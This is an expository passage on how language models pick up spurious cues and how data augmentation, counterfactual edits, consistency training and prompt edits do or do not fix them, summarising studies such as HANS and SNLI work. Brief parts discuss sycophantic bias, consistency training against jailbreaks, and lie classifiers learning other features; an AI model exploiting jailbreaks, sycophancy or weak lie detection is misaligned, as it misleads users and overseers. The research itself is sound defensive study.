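A language model can write examples much faster than people can, but its examples may be more alike than theirs. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave several models the instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received, then checked 300 labels from each model by hand. They agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, slightly more than the 92.7% for SNLI itself, but with only 77% of PaLM 2's, so they left PaLM 2 out of the later tests.

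Even with good labels, the wording of a hypothesis often gave away its label. A hypothesis-only classifier was right 86% to 96% of the time on the three remaining model-written datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI. GPT-4 had used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, typically to contradict whatever the people in the premise were doing. Some of Llama 2's giveaway words came from an example in the prompt. Checking the labels would not reveal these patterns, so a developer should also train a partial-input classifier on the new data. Newer models than these may write more varied text.

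Asking a model to edit existing text instead of writing new text leaves less room for such habits. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) looked for two-word phrases in SNLI hypotheses that strongly predicted a label, such as "Nobody is", which always appeared with the contradiction label. GPT-5 mini then edited the premise to change the label, keeping the hypothesis the same. In one pair, the hypothesis is that the boys are outside, and the new premise puts their trampoline inside.

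GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked whether each edit was small and natural and had the right label. Román Jaimes kept only the edits that both models accepted, then used 14,631 originals and their edited versions to train an ELECTRA-Small model already trained on SNLI. A pair again counts as consistent only if the model labels both versions correctly.

| Further training | Accuracy on ordinary SNLI | Consistency on edited pairs |
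|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 63.5% |
| Pairs only | 84.1% | 81.0% |
| Pairs and an equal amount of ordinary SNLI data | 88.4% | 81.0% |

Román Jaimes attributes the 5.3-point loss from training on pairs alone to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned before. Mixing in ordinary examples, freshly sampled for each pass through the data, avoided most of the loss.

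The method also created a new label imbalance, which may explain part of the loss. Edits turned neutral examples into contradictions or implications but never produced neutral ones, so only one in six of the paired examples was neutral, compared with one in three in SNLI.

The gain in consistency may be inflated too, because the same procedure produced the test pairs, and a model can learn GPT-5 mini's editing style. GPT-5 mini was also one of the judges used to evaluate its own edits. Requiring a valid label change has another drawback, according to *iFlip* (2026), which describes a method for revising edits in response to feedback. Edits that changed the label more reliably also tended to change more of the text, which leaves more room for accidental cues.

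### From errors to new data

Several recent systems automate the steps from finding errors to producing training data. PaDA-Agent, which Song, Razdan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Generalization Patterns*, developed at Amazon Web Services, works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a small model and collect its errors on a validation set, which is separate from the training data.
2. Have a larger model suggest a cause for each of 50 errors, group the explanations by similarity, and write a plan for new examples for each group.
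3. Apply these plans to examples from the training set. Write other new examples based on errors the small model made in training.
4. Have another model rate each batch for usefulness, relevance and how well it follows the plan. Rewrite batches that score below 7 out of 10, up to three times.
5. Add the new examples, train again and repeat.

The small model never trains on the validation examples, but they shape the new data, so the validation score is no longer an independent measure of success. The developer needs a separate test set, which Song and colleagues had.

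The system was tested on Llama 3.2 1B, with Llama 3.3 70B writing the examples and Claude 3.5 Haiku checking them. It was compared with AugGPT, which rewords training examples, and LLMs-as-Instructors, which writes new examples from errors on the training set. The table shows accuracy with 1,000 original training examples.

| Test | Fine-tuning alone | AugGPT | LLMs-as-Instructors | PaDA-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
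| ARC Challenge (science) | 52.6% | 53.8% | 49.2% | 54.6% |
| GSM8K (maths) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.5% | 30.3% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 24.2% | 45.2% | 47.4% | 51.2% |
| SQuAD (reading) | 60.4% | 59.4% | 63.2% | 63.6% |

Song and colleagues report an average relative gain of 32% over fine-tuning alone, but most of it comes from HellaSwag, a test with four options per question on which the model with fine-tuning alone did no better than random guessing. Without HellaSwag, the average gain is about 5%. With 500 test questions, each accuracy has a margin of error of about ±4 percentage points, so the gains on the other tests could be due to chance.

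Removing the plans based on validation errors lowered accuracy by 3.8 points on HellaSwag and 0.3 on ARC Challenge. This is modest evidence that analysing validation errors helps. It provides little evidence about shortcuts, because the researchers measured overall accuracy and did not test whether the model had stopped relying on a particular cue.

Huang and colleagues retrained two models on failures that ProbeLLM, their automated search, had found. They mixed in questions the models had answered correctly, so that the models would not forget what they could already do. For each question, the model wrote eight answers, and GPT-5.2 gave a reward of 1 to those it judged correct and 0 to the rest.

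Accuracy on error-prone questions improved as the training set grew to 150 or 200 examples, then dropped slightly. Huang and colleagues suggest that larger sets contained many similar failures and taught the models narrow patterns. Accuracy on ordinary benchmark questions stayed stable. The error-prone test questions came from the same search as the training failures, so the gains apply to similar problems.

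Generating a test question cost less than $0.10, and human reviewers found the reference answer correct for 93.6% of the questions they checked. A wrong reference answer can make a correct response look like a failure, so wrong answers may be more common in the training set, which is drawn from failures. Training on them would teach the model mistakes.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) designed the third system, SMF, in *Truth over Tricks* for misinformation detectors that rely on style. SMF uses a language model to rewrite every text, rather than starting from individual errors. It does this both before training and before the detector makes a prediction. The model can paraphrase the text, summarise the facts, or replace a known cue with a neutral version, for example by making the tone less emotional.

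To test SMF, the researchers used Llama 3 8B to plant cues in 16 datasets. They paired a cue, such as simple or complex wording, with real or false news in the training data, then reversed the pairing in the test data. A detector that relies on the cue will therefore score far below 50%. The table shows the average accuracy of BERT, which reached 78.1% on the unaltered data.

| Planted cue | No rewriting | Paraphrase | Summary | Neutral version |
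|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word choice | 7.0% | 63.4% | 45.2% | 49.1% |
| Tone | 8.8% | 58.6% | 55.9% | 57.1% |
| Sentiment | 9.1% | 14.7% | 40.0% | 34.9% |
| Author's age | 73.4% | 71.1% | 71.7% | 71.8% |
| Author's gender | 74.3% | 71.5% | 70.5% | 71.1% |

Wan and colleagues report relative gains of up to 838%, but that figure comes from a detector that rose from 6.8% to 63.9%. Many of the improved scores are still below 50%. With the sentiment cue, Llama 3 scored 52.6% with no training on the task, better than even the best version of BERT.

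The best rewriting method depended on the cue. Paraphrasing worked best for word choice but hardly helped with sentiment, probably because a faithful paraphrase keeps the emotional tone. Combining methods can work better than using one alone. On a dataset about vaccines, another detector, DeBERTa, scored 44.8% on the sentiment test with neutral rewriting and 69.2% with summaries added.

Rewriting also hurts the detector when there is no strong cue to remove. Llama 3 could not convincingly imitate authors of a certain age or gender, so those planted cues had little effect, and rewriting lowered BERT's accuracy by about 2 to 4 points. The rewriting may have removed or changed details that help distinguish real news from false. SMF also requires an extra language model call for every text the detector processes.

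### Whether to include rationales

An added example can contain just an input and its label, or it can also include a rationale that explains the label. For a negative article with "recall" in the headline, the rationale might point out that the body describes a petition to remove a mayor. The evidence is mixed on whether rationales help the model learn the intended rule.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, trained two versions of LLaMA-2-7B on 18 tasks, with up to 20,000 examples per task. One learned to give only the answer, and the other to write a rationale first. GPT-3.5 generated the rationales, and the researchers kept those that led to the right answer.

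Rationales lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 tasks. They helped most with maths, where accuracy rose by more than 40 percentage points on all four datasets. They tended to help more on tasks where training on answers alone had worked poorly. The same tasks gained or lost accuracy when the researchers tried other models, prompts and sources of rationales, but they didn't train any modern reasoning models.

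To find out why accuracy fell, Zhu and colleagues replaced the rationales with meaningless filler of the same length. Accuracy returned to about the level of training on answers alone, so the content of the rationales had caused the harm. They also examined 100 cases in which only the model trained with rationales was wrong. Its reasoning was illogical in 57 of them, missed the point of the question in 18, and only restated the problem in 23.

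Rationales often brought the models' confidence closer to their accuracy. The researchers had each model answer every question ten times and measured its confidence as the share of answers that agreed. On the five tasks with the largest improvement, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 51 percentage points to 6. A smaller gap could help a developer who sends uncertain cases to a person, even if accuracy doesn't improve.

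The experiment did not test whether rationales make a model less dependent on a shortcut. Keeping every rationale that leads to the right answer could even increase that dependence. In the recall data, the rationale "the headline mentions a recall, so this is a product recall" gives the right answer for 800 of the 1,000 positives, and the filter would keep it in all 800 cases. Minimal pairs allow a stricter check, because when two articles have the same headline but different labels, a useful rationale has to mention the difference in their bodies.

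## Whether training fixes generalise

Retraining a model on targeted data usually improves its answers to examples like the added ones. To find out whether it does more than that, developers can ask four questions:

1. Does the fix hold for new examples from the same template?
2. Does it hold for the same cue in new wording?
3. Does it hold for a different cue?
4. Does it help on natural data, meaning text that nobody wrote to test the cue?

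Suppose a developer retrains the product-recall classifier on articles about recall elections, which have "recall" in the headline but don't report a product recall. An article about a recall election in another town tests the same template. One about a government recalling its ambassador tests the same cue in new wording, and one with "safety alert" in the headline tests a different cue. Testing on a week of ordinary news shows the effect on natural data. The classifier could pass the election test by learning that articles about elections never report product recalls, and still give the headline too much weight in other articles.

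### New examples from the same template

Researchers have long tried such fixes in natural language inference. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models rely on three heuristics. In the table, the second and third are each a special case of the one above.

| Heuristic | The model assumes that a premise implies | Premise | Hypothesis that doesn't follow |
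|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | Any complete grammatical unit in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

MNLI, a training set similar to SNLI but with more varied text, contains 2,158 examples that support the overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it. If a third of all pairs in MNLI are implications, the cue term is about 2.8. In 133 of the 261 counterexamples, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, so a model could learn a second shortcut for these and keep the overlap heuristic.

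To test for the heuristics, McCoy and colleagues built a dataset called HANS from 30 templates, with 1,000 examples each. The heuristics give the right answer for half of the templates and the wrong one for the rest. BERT, trained on MNLI, scored 84% on MNLI's test set. On HANS, it correctly labelled 95% to 99% of the pairs where a heuristic works and 4% to 16% of the pairs where the heuristic fails. Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample from HANS.

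McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples from the 30 templates used to build HANS to the MNLI training data, increasing it by about 8%. BERT's accuracy rose to 100% on every part of HANS and hardly changed on MNLI. This shows only that the fix generalises to new examples from the same templates, since a model that had memorised the templates would do just as well.

Added data can't teach a model a distinction it can't represent. One of the older models in the study ignores word order, so it can't distinguish "the doctor paid the actor" from "the actor paid the doctor". After the same retraining, it correctly classified only 26% of the overlap pairs in which the first sentence doesn't imply the second, and its accuracy on MNLI fell from 72.4% to 66.0%.

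In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) proposed using this kind of retraining for diagnosis. They train a model on an ordinary dataset, continue training on a few examples from a challenge set (examples written to expose a weakness), and then test the model on held-out examples from both. The table shows how they interpret the results.

| Accuracy on the challenge set | Accuracy on the ordinary set | Likely explanation |
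|---|---|---|
| Rises to the ordinary level | Stays the same | The original training data lacked such examples |
| Stays low | Stays the same | This kind of model can't handle the problem |
| Rises or stays low | Falls | The two sets conflict, for example because one has giveaways that the other lacks |

Retraining ESIM, an older inference model, on 100 examples closed more than 90% of the gap on challenge sets for word overlap and negation, with little effect on its ordinary accuracy. But these sets add a fixed phrase to every hypothesis, either "and true is true" or "and false is not true", so the model could close the gap by learning to ignore that phrase. Retraining hardly helped with spelling errors, even in a version of ESIM that also takes individual letters as input.

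ESIM also needed only 100 examples to close the whole gap on a set of numerical problems, though its accuracy on ordinary data fell substantially. Liu and colleagues found that 35% of the hypotheses in the set contain "more than" or "less than", and that 95% of these have the label "neutral". Three simple rules of this kind were enough to score above 80%, so ESIM probably learned new shortcuts that work only on the challenge set, rather than learning arithmetic from so few examples.

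Something similar probably happened with a reading comprehension set that adds a misleading sentence to each passage. Training on 400 examples closed more than 60% of the gap for BiDAF but lowered performance on ordinary passages by 7%. The misleading sentence always came last, so a model could do well by ignoring the end of the passage. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports the same trade-off for questions about tables. Training on 100 to 300 edited examples improved accuracy on similar edits but lowered it on the original test sets.

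### The same cue in new wording

McCoy and colleagues checked whether their models had only memorised the templates. They repeated the training five times, each time leaving out six of the 30 templates and testing the model on those six. The table shows BERT's accuracy on some of the omitted templates before any training on HANS-like examples and after training on the other 24.

| Type of sentence left out | Implied, before | Implied, after | Not implied, before | Not implied, after |
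|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverb ("certainly" or "probably") | 100% | 96% | 8% | 84% |
| Extra phrase ("the judge behind the manager") | 100% | 100% | 25% | 97% |
| Clause after a verb ("remembered that" or "said that") | 99% | 43% | 22% | 98% |
| Clause after "because" or "unless" | 100% | 3% | 50% | 100% |
| Passive premise | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 30 templates | 98% | 73% | 12% | 56% |

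The fix did transfer to adverbs and extra phrases, but the 100% for "unless" is misleading. BERT also rejected nearly all the "because" sentences, even though those are implications. It had changed its default answer for clauses of this kind and wasn't distinguishing between them.

Before the fix, BERT answered "implied" for 98% of the pairs that were implications and 88% of those that weren't. The difference between these rates, called selectivity, reflects both kinds of error and was 0.10. After the fix, selectivity rose to 1.00 on templates included in training but only 0.28 on templates left out, so most of the improvement did not carry over.

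The passive sentences show that BERT instead learned to treat a passive premise as a cue for the label. In one run, none of the passive premises in the training data implied their hypotheses, and BERT then rejected every passive example in which the premise did imply the hypothesis. In another run, all the passive premises in training implied their hypotheses, and BERT accepted every passive example in which the premise did not.

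McCoy and colleagues also tried an outside dataset of comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another. It tests word overlap with a different vocabulary and a construction that HANS doesn't contain. On pairs where the first sentence didn't imply the second, training with the HANS-like examples raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. They suggest this is because most HANS sentences are short.

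### A smaller and more varied addition

Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, considered two explanations for BERT's failure on HANS. BERT might not know enough about sentence structure, or it might know enough but not use that knowledge because few MNLI examples show that the task requires it. If the second explanation is right, training on a few examples of one construction should also improve BERT's answers on others.

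They took sentences from MNLI, swapped the subject and object, and labelled each pair of original and swapped sentences as non-entailment. One swap turned "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" into "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". Some swapped sentences were unnatural, and some labels were wrong. For example, if the buyer met the seller, the seller probably met the buyer.

Over 100 training runs, BERT had averaged 28% accuracy on overlap pairs that weren't implications. This rose to 46% with 101 added training pairs, 71% with 405 and 73% with 1,215. Even the largest set was well under 1% of the training data, and accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. Adding pairs with randomly shuffled words and random labels didn't significantly improve accuracy, so the gain depended on showing how word order changes the meaning.

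The fix also helped with constructions absent from the added data. With 1,215 added pairs, accuracy rose from 41% to 89% on sentences with an extra phrase and from 33% to 83% on sentences with a relative clause, such as "who the tourists saw". This supports the view that BERT already had much of the knowledge it needed. On passives, accuracy rose only from 1% to 13%, so BERT may lack the knowledge it needs for those.

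Min and colleagues also report that accuracy fell on pairs that were implications. The table shows accuracy on implications and non-implications before and after adding 1,215 swapped pairs. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of pair.

| Heuristic | Not implied | Implied | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 28% → 73% | 96% → 77% | 62.0% → 75.0% |
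| Subsequence | 5% → 23% | 99% → 85% | 52.0% → 54.0% |
| Constituent | 13% → 18% | 99% → 97% | 56.0% → 57.5% |

For lexical overlap, the gain of 45 percentage points shrinks to 13 when the score includes pairs with both labels. For the subsequence heuristic, BERT rejected more pairs of both kinds and barely improved at telling them apart. This is partly an *over-correction*, a fix that makes the model ignore a useful cue or give the cautious answer when that answer is wrong.

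The choice of added examples probably contributed. Every swapped pair had the same label, as when the developer in the product-recall example adds only negatives with "recall" in the headline. Min and colleagues also tried a mixture of swapped sentences and passive rewrites, some of which were implications. With 405 of these added, BERT scored 64% on overlap pairs that weren't implications and 92% on those that were, for a balanced accuracy of 78%. Min and colleagues call swapping alone the most effective strategy because they compare the strategies on pairs that aren't implications. On HANS as a whole, the mixture did slightly better, scoring 65% against 63% for the same number of swapped pairs.

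### When the deciding fact is too rare without the cue

The balance between the two kinds of counterexample can determine whether a fix works. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, studied this with an artificial task. Each input was a sequence of ten numbers, and the right label depended on a property such as whether two neighbouring numbers were equal. The cue was the number 2 anywhere in the sequence. Each of the 200,000 original training examples had either both the property and the cue or neither, so the cue always predicted the label.

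They then added up to 100,000 counterexamples of each kind, some with only the cue and others with only the property. In the recall data, these would be negatives with "recall" in the headline and positives without it. They trained 1,191 small networks with different combinations.

Adding sequences with only the cue to the training data made the networks better at rejecting such sequences, but did not significantly affect their accuracy on sequences with only the property. For the hardest property, equal neighbours, when the training data contained ten or fewer property-only sequences, no number of cue-only sequences helped the networks recognise property-only ones.

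The reason is that "no 2, so label 0" remains a nearly perfect rule for this training data. A network can learn to check for equal neighbours in sequences that contain a 2 and still reject every sequence without one. Similarly, if every product recall in the training data has "recall" in the headline, thousands of articles about recall elections can teach the classifier to check the body when the headline contains the word, but they won't teach it to detect a product recall when the word is missing.

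Jha and colleagues point out that templates can easily generate counterexamples in which two sentences share words but the first doesn't imply the second. People probably have to write the other kind, in which the first sentence implies the second but shares no words with it. Developers therefore tend to add the first kind.

A small number of counterexamples can even make a model worse. With up to about 2,000 added sequences that had only the property (1% of the training data), the networks got better at accepting such sequences but no better, and sometimes worse, at rejecting sequences with neither feature. This pattern fits a switch from "no 2, so label 0" to "no 2, so label 1", another shortcut based on the same cue. All the accuracies rose together only when more sequences were added. A test using only the added kind of example would have shown steady improvement.

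The difficulty of the intended rule also mattered. When the property was that the sequence contained a 1, the networks learned it even if only one example in 10,000 separated it from the cue, a 2 in the sequence. When the property was that two neighbouring symbols were equal, the networks could stop relying on the 2 without learning to use the property reliably. These networks had no pretraining, so the numbers don't apply directly to language models. BERT needed only 405 swapped pairs, probably because it already had a good representation of subjects and objects.

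### A different cue

Some fixes train a model to give the same answer with and without a cue. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, tested whether this also protects against cues that were not in the training data. The method has three steps:

1. Give the model a question without the cue, and save its reasoning and answer.
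2. Add the cue to the question, in this case a user's suggestion that a randomly chosen option is correct.
3. Train the model to respond to the new prompt with the reasoning and answer it gave in step 1.

The method trains the model to respond to a prompt with the cue as it would without it, so it doesn't need correct answers. Chua and colleagues used it to train GPT-3.5, an old model by current standards, on 10,000 such examples and an equal number of ordinary instructions. They also trained a control model on prompts without the cue, paired with its own answers to them.

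They measured the effect of each cue on questions from other datasets. For most cues, the measure was how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the cue pointed to it:

biased reasoning rate = share choosing the wrong answer with the cue − share choosing it without

For "Are you sure?" and answer order, they instead counted how often the model changed its answer. The first row of the table shows the cue used in training.

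| Cue | Before | Control | After consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Worked example with a wrong label | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Black square next to an option | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| Irrelevant fact about an option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Model's own earlier wrong answer | 33% | 32% | 25% |
| Misleading outcomes of bets | 34% | 33% | 25% |
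| Argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of the answers | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average without the trained cue | 43% | 38% | 27% |

The training reduced the effect of the other cues by 37% on average, compared with 12% in the control. This is good evidence of transfer, because the black square, for example, has little in common with a user's opinion. But the reduction varied from 71% for the wrongly labelled example to almost nothing for answer order. Chua and colleagues suggest that answer order is harder to correct because the prompt contains no text that the model can learn to ignore. An argument may also be harder to correct, because the model can copy its flawed steps instead of just being drawn to an answer.

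Varying the training prompts made a large difference. Chua and colleagues had GPT-4 write 64 paraphrases of the suggestion and also varied its position in the prompt. When they used a single version, the effect of the other cues fell by only 20%.

During training, the suggested option was random, so it was sometimes right, and the model could not do well by rejecting every suggestion. The suggestions in the tests were always wrong, so the tests can't distinguish a model that ignores suggestions from one that has become too ready to contradict them. If real users' suggestions are right more often than chance, even a model that ignores them loses useful evidence. Testing pairs of questions, one with a right suggestion and one with a wrong one, would show whether the training had over-corrected.

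*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compares this method, which makes the model's outputs consistent, with one that makes its internal activations consistent. Training on outputs protected better against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Training on activations had almost no effect on how often the model refused harmless requests, so it suits cases where over-correction is the main concern. Both methods use fresh responses from the model, so they avoid training it on outdated answers from an earlier version. But if the model gives a wrong answer without the cue, consistency training teaches it to give the same wrong answer with the cue.

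### Natural data and the dispute over human edits

The best evidence that a fix helps on natural data comes from the edited film reviews of Kaushik and colleagues. They trained some models on original and edited reviews together and others on the same number of ordinary reviews, about 3,400 each, then tested both on text from other sources.

| Test data | LSTM, ordinary reviews | LSTM, with edits | BERT, ordinary reviews | BERT, with edits |
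|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 65.9% | 82.7% | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Twitter | 55.3% | 68.7% | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 78.0% | 86.2% | 85.3% | 89.4% |

The edits raised accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons across five types of model and three test sets. In simple word-based classifiers, irrelevant words such as "romantic" and "horror" also stopped predicting the sentiment. The editors had not changed these words, so they appeared equally often with both labels.

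A model might recognise edited reviews and treat them differently. BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the edits left traces. Recognising edits can't explain the gains on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp, though, because nobody had edited those texts.

The results for natural language inference were less encouraging. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, used the sentence pairs that Kaushik and colleagues had collected from SNLI. They trained separate RoBERTa models on 8,300 originals and edits combined, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples, and on the 1,700 originals alone, then tested all three models on MNLI.

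Adding the edits to the 1,700 originals helped, but adding the same number of ordinary examples helped just as much. If an edit takes as long to write as a new example, edits have no clear advantage. On the challenge set that adds "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, the model trained with edits did worse than the other two models. Huang and colleagues also found that the edited data contained only about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences as the ordinary data, because each edit repeats most of its original.

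### Why narrow edits can do harm

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation for why training on edited examples may not generalise. For example, if a premise describes two children eating a pizza, it implies the hypothesis that two children are eating. An editor can turn the implication into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis. Every other word in the hypothesis then appears once with each label, so none of them predicts the label in this pair. This is the intended effect for words that are only spurious cues, but it also affects "two", even though changing "two" to "three" would have changed the label as well.

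A model trained on edited examples learns to use whatever the editors changed and to ignore everything else, including legitimate evidence. Joshi and He show that, in a simple linear model, edits can increase the error if they change too little of the legitimate evidence.

To test this on real data, they sorted the SNLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time, using 700 original examples and their 700 edited versions. They trained the comparison model on 1,400 ordinary examples. Each column in the table shows accuracy on one type of edit.

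| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number or quantity changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Word replacements | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on other insertions by 4.4 percentage points but lowered it by 14.3 points on changes to negation. Training on phrase replacements did less harm, probably because they cover a wider range of changes. Results also varied by task. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, training with word replacements improved accuracy on every other type of edit, by between 2 and 12 points.

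With the number of training examples fixed at 1,400, accuracy on a different dataset, MNLI, also rose as the training data included more types of edit. But collecting more edits in the same way did not keep adding variety. Above about 2,000 examples, ordinary SNLI data gave better results on MNLI than edited data of the same size.

The benefit also depended on the model. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI after training on edited data and 59.7% after training on ordinary data, a negligible difference. RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, scored lower with edited data (70.0%) than with ordinary data (73.8%). Kaushik and colleagues' results partly fit this pattern, since the gains were much smaller for BERT than for the LSTM, which had no pretraining. A stronger model may already have learned most of what it could learn from the edits.

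The difference between tasks may have a similar explanation. An editor can change the sentiment of a film review in many places, but a short hypothesis often needs only one new word. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) gives some evidence that variety matters. It describes a method for generating looser rewrites of film reviews, and training on these gave better results than training on the human edits for most sentiment data from other sources. The human edits still worked better on tests made of human edits, as we would expect if models partly learn the style of the edits.

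None of this shows how human edits would affect the strongest current models. MNLI is also only partly natural data, because crowd workers wrote its hypotheses. Even so, a large gain on edited test examples is poor evidence of a gain on other data.

### Which cue takes over

Weakening one cue can strengthen another, as Joshi and He found in the SNLI edits, which were meant to remove cues that give away the label. Hypotheses with "no" or "not" were already mostly contradictions, and the edits increased that share. On MNLI pairs that contain one of these words but aren't contradictions, accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary data and 55.7% after training on edited data. The edits also made implications more common among pairs with high word overlap, the pattern behind the first HANS heuristic.

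Experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, suggest that it is possible to predict which of two cues a model will use. In one experiment, the model learned to separate Spanish computer code from English prose, so language and type of text were equally good guides to the label. On Spanish prose and English code, it followed the language. Repeating this with 663 pairs drawn from 37 features gave each feature a *strength*, a number on the log-odds scale:

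log-odds in favour of following A over B ≈ strength of A − strength of B

When a pair of features was left out of the calculation, the strengths still correctly predicted which of the two the model would follow in 92.4% of cases. Language and the use of digits in place of letters were among the strongest features, while lying, sycophancy and harmful advice were among the weakest. A classifier meant to detect lies may therefore learn some other feature that occurs alongside lying in its training data. The three weak features, especially harmful advice, were stronger in a larger model with 27 billion parameters.

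Strengths help to explain why a successful fix can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged. Suppose the word "recall" in a headline has a strength of 12, a news outlet's house style 8 and the facts in the body 3, and all three predict the label in training. If new data break the link between the headline word and the label, house style is still stronger than the facts by 5. The classifier will do better on the developer's headline test, but it will now rely on house style instead. In Verma's fake-news corpus, for example, house style still predicted the labels without the news agency's name.

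The same experiments tested how far counterexamples can overcome a stronger cue. The model trained on three of the four combinations of two features, with the third labelled according to the weaker, intended feature. In the code example, that could mean adding Spanish prose with the label for prose and testing on English code. The model then got the fourth combination right in 69% of pairs, but it failed consistently when the cue was stronger by more than about 12.7. Most failures involved behaviours such as lying. With fewer added examples, their number mattered more than their share of the training data.

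## Changing the prompt

Many developers can't retrain the model they use, because they can access it only through another company's service. They can still make a *prompt edit*, which changes the instructions or worked examples given to the model without changing its weights. Prompt edits are quick and easy to try, but like new training data, they may fix only the tested cases or over-correct.

Suppose a general-purpose language model takes over the product-recall task and gives too much weight to the word "recall" in headlines. The most direct prompt edit is to tell the model to ignore that word in headlines. If the model does so, it loses the evidence the word does provide. The instruction also doesn't cover other cues, such as "safety alert".

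The prompt can also tell the model to list the deciding facts, such as which product a company withdrew and why, before it answers. The developer can do this without knowing the cue. But a model can write down the deciding fact and then answer as if it hadn't, as many models did with the impossible plans in SaliTrap.

A developer can also add counterexamples to the prompt, such as an article about a recall election with the label "no". As with training data, the prompt needs articles about real product recalls, some with the word "recall" in the headline and some without.

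Adding worked examples to a prompt can have a large effect on accuracy. In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) had GPT-5.4 classify messages from economics experiments. When the prompt contained only one-line category descriptions, adding examples raised accuracy by 17 to 37 percentage points on three tasks. When the prompt already contained detailed instructions, examples added 14 points on one task and made no significant difference on the other two. The examples were not chosen as counterexamples to a known shortcut.

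### Rewriting a prompt from its errors

A language model can also write the edits. Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) describe one method in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*:

1. Run the current prompt on a batch of labelled examples and collect the errors.
2. Show a language model the prompt and a few of the errors, and ask what is wrong with the prompt.
3. Have the model rewrite the prompt to address each criticism, then paraphrase the new versions.
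4. Test the candidates on samples of labelled examples, with more tests for the promising ones.
5. Keep the best few prompts and repeat the process from each.

In the recall task, the errors in step 2 might all be articles about recall elections. The model could then add a line to the prompt excluding politics. The score in step 4 would rise, but the headline would still influence the answers for articles about faulty products. An edit that addressed the headline's influence might score no better, because the same election articles would dominate the test.

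*Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that models used to rewrite prompts struggled to identify the true causes of errors. Their criticisms tended to reflect their prior beliefs about the task more than the errors themselves. Even when a criticism was valid, the models often failed to write a suitable prompt in one step, partly because the target model responded unpredictably. Newer models may do better, but in tests by Chirkova and colleagues, GPT-4o's explanations of failures matched human ones in only two-thirds of cases.

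The method can still find a better prompt after a wrong diagnosis, because step 4 discards edits that don't help. For the same reason, a higher score is little evidence that the diagnosis was right.

Choosing the highest-scoring prompt from many candidates also inflates its score. If 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 70% and each is tested on its own random sample of 100 examples, the best will typically score about 78%. The developer therefore needs to test the chosen prompt on a separate set of examples. Optimising the prompt may also bring little improvement. Çelebi and Penczynski cite a study of systems with several AI components in which automatic optimisation was no better than a coin flip on tasks that already suited the model's default behaviour.

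### One reasoning prompt, alone and in a product

Jo tested prompt edits on the car wash question, with the car wash 100 metres away. In the main edit, Jo told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work through the situation, task, action and result before answering. This framework, called STAR, comes from job interview preparation. In another edit, Jo added a user profile that listed the car as parked in the driveway at home. Jo ran each version 20 times.

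| Instructions before the question | Right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Role of an expert adviser | 0 |
| Role and profile | 6 |
| Role and STAR | 17 |
| Role, STAR and profile | 19 |
| Role, STAR, profile and further background | 20 |

STAR helped much more than the profile did, and the difference between 17 and 6 is unlikely to be due to chance. Jo credits the profile with a further 10 percentage points and the background with 5, but these gains amount to two answers and one answer respectively. Even the combined gain, from 17 to 20, would arise by chance about 23% of the time.

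Jo's explanation focuses on the task step. When the prompt contained only STAR and the role, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 right answers, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones. Writing down the goal may have led the model to use the missing fact, although the model could also have worded the goal to fit an answer it was already likely to give.

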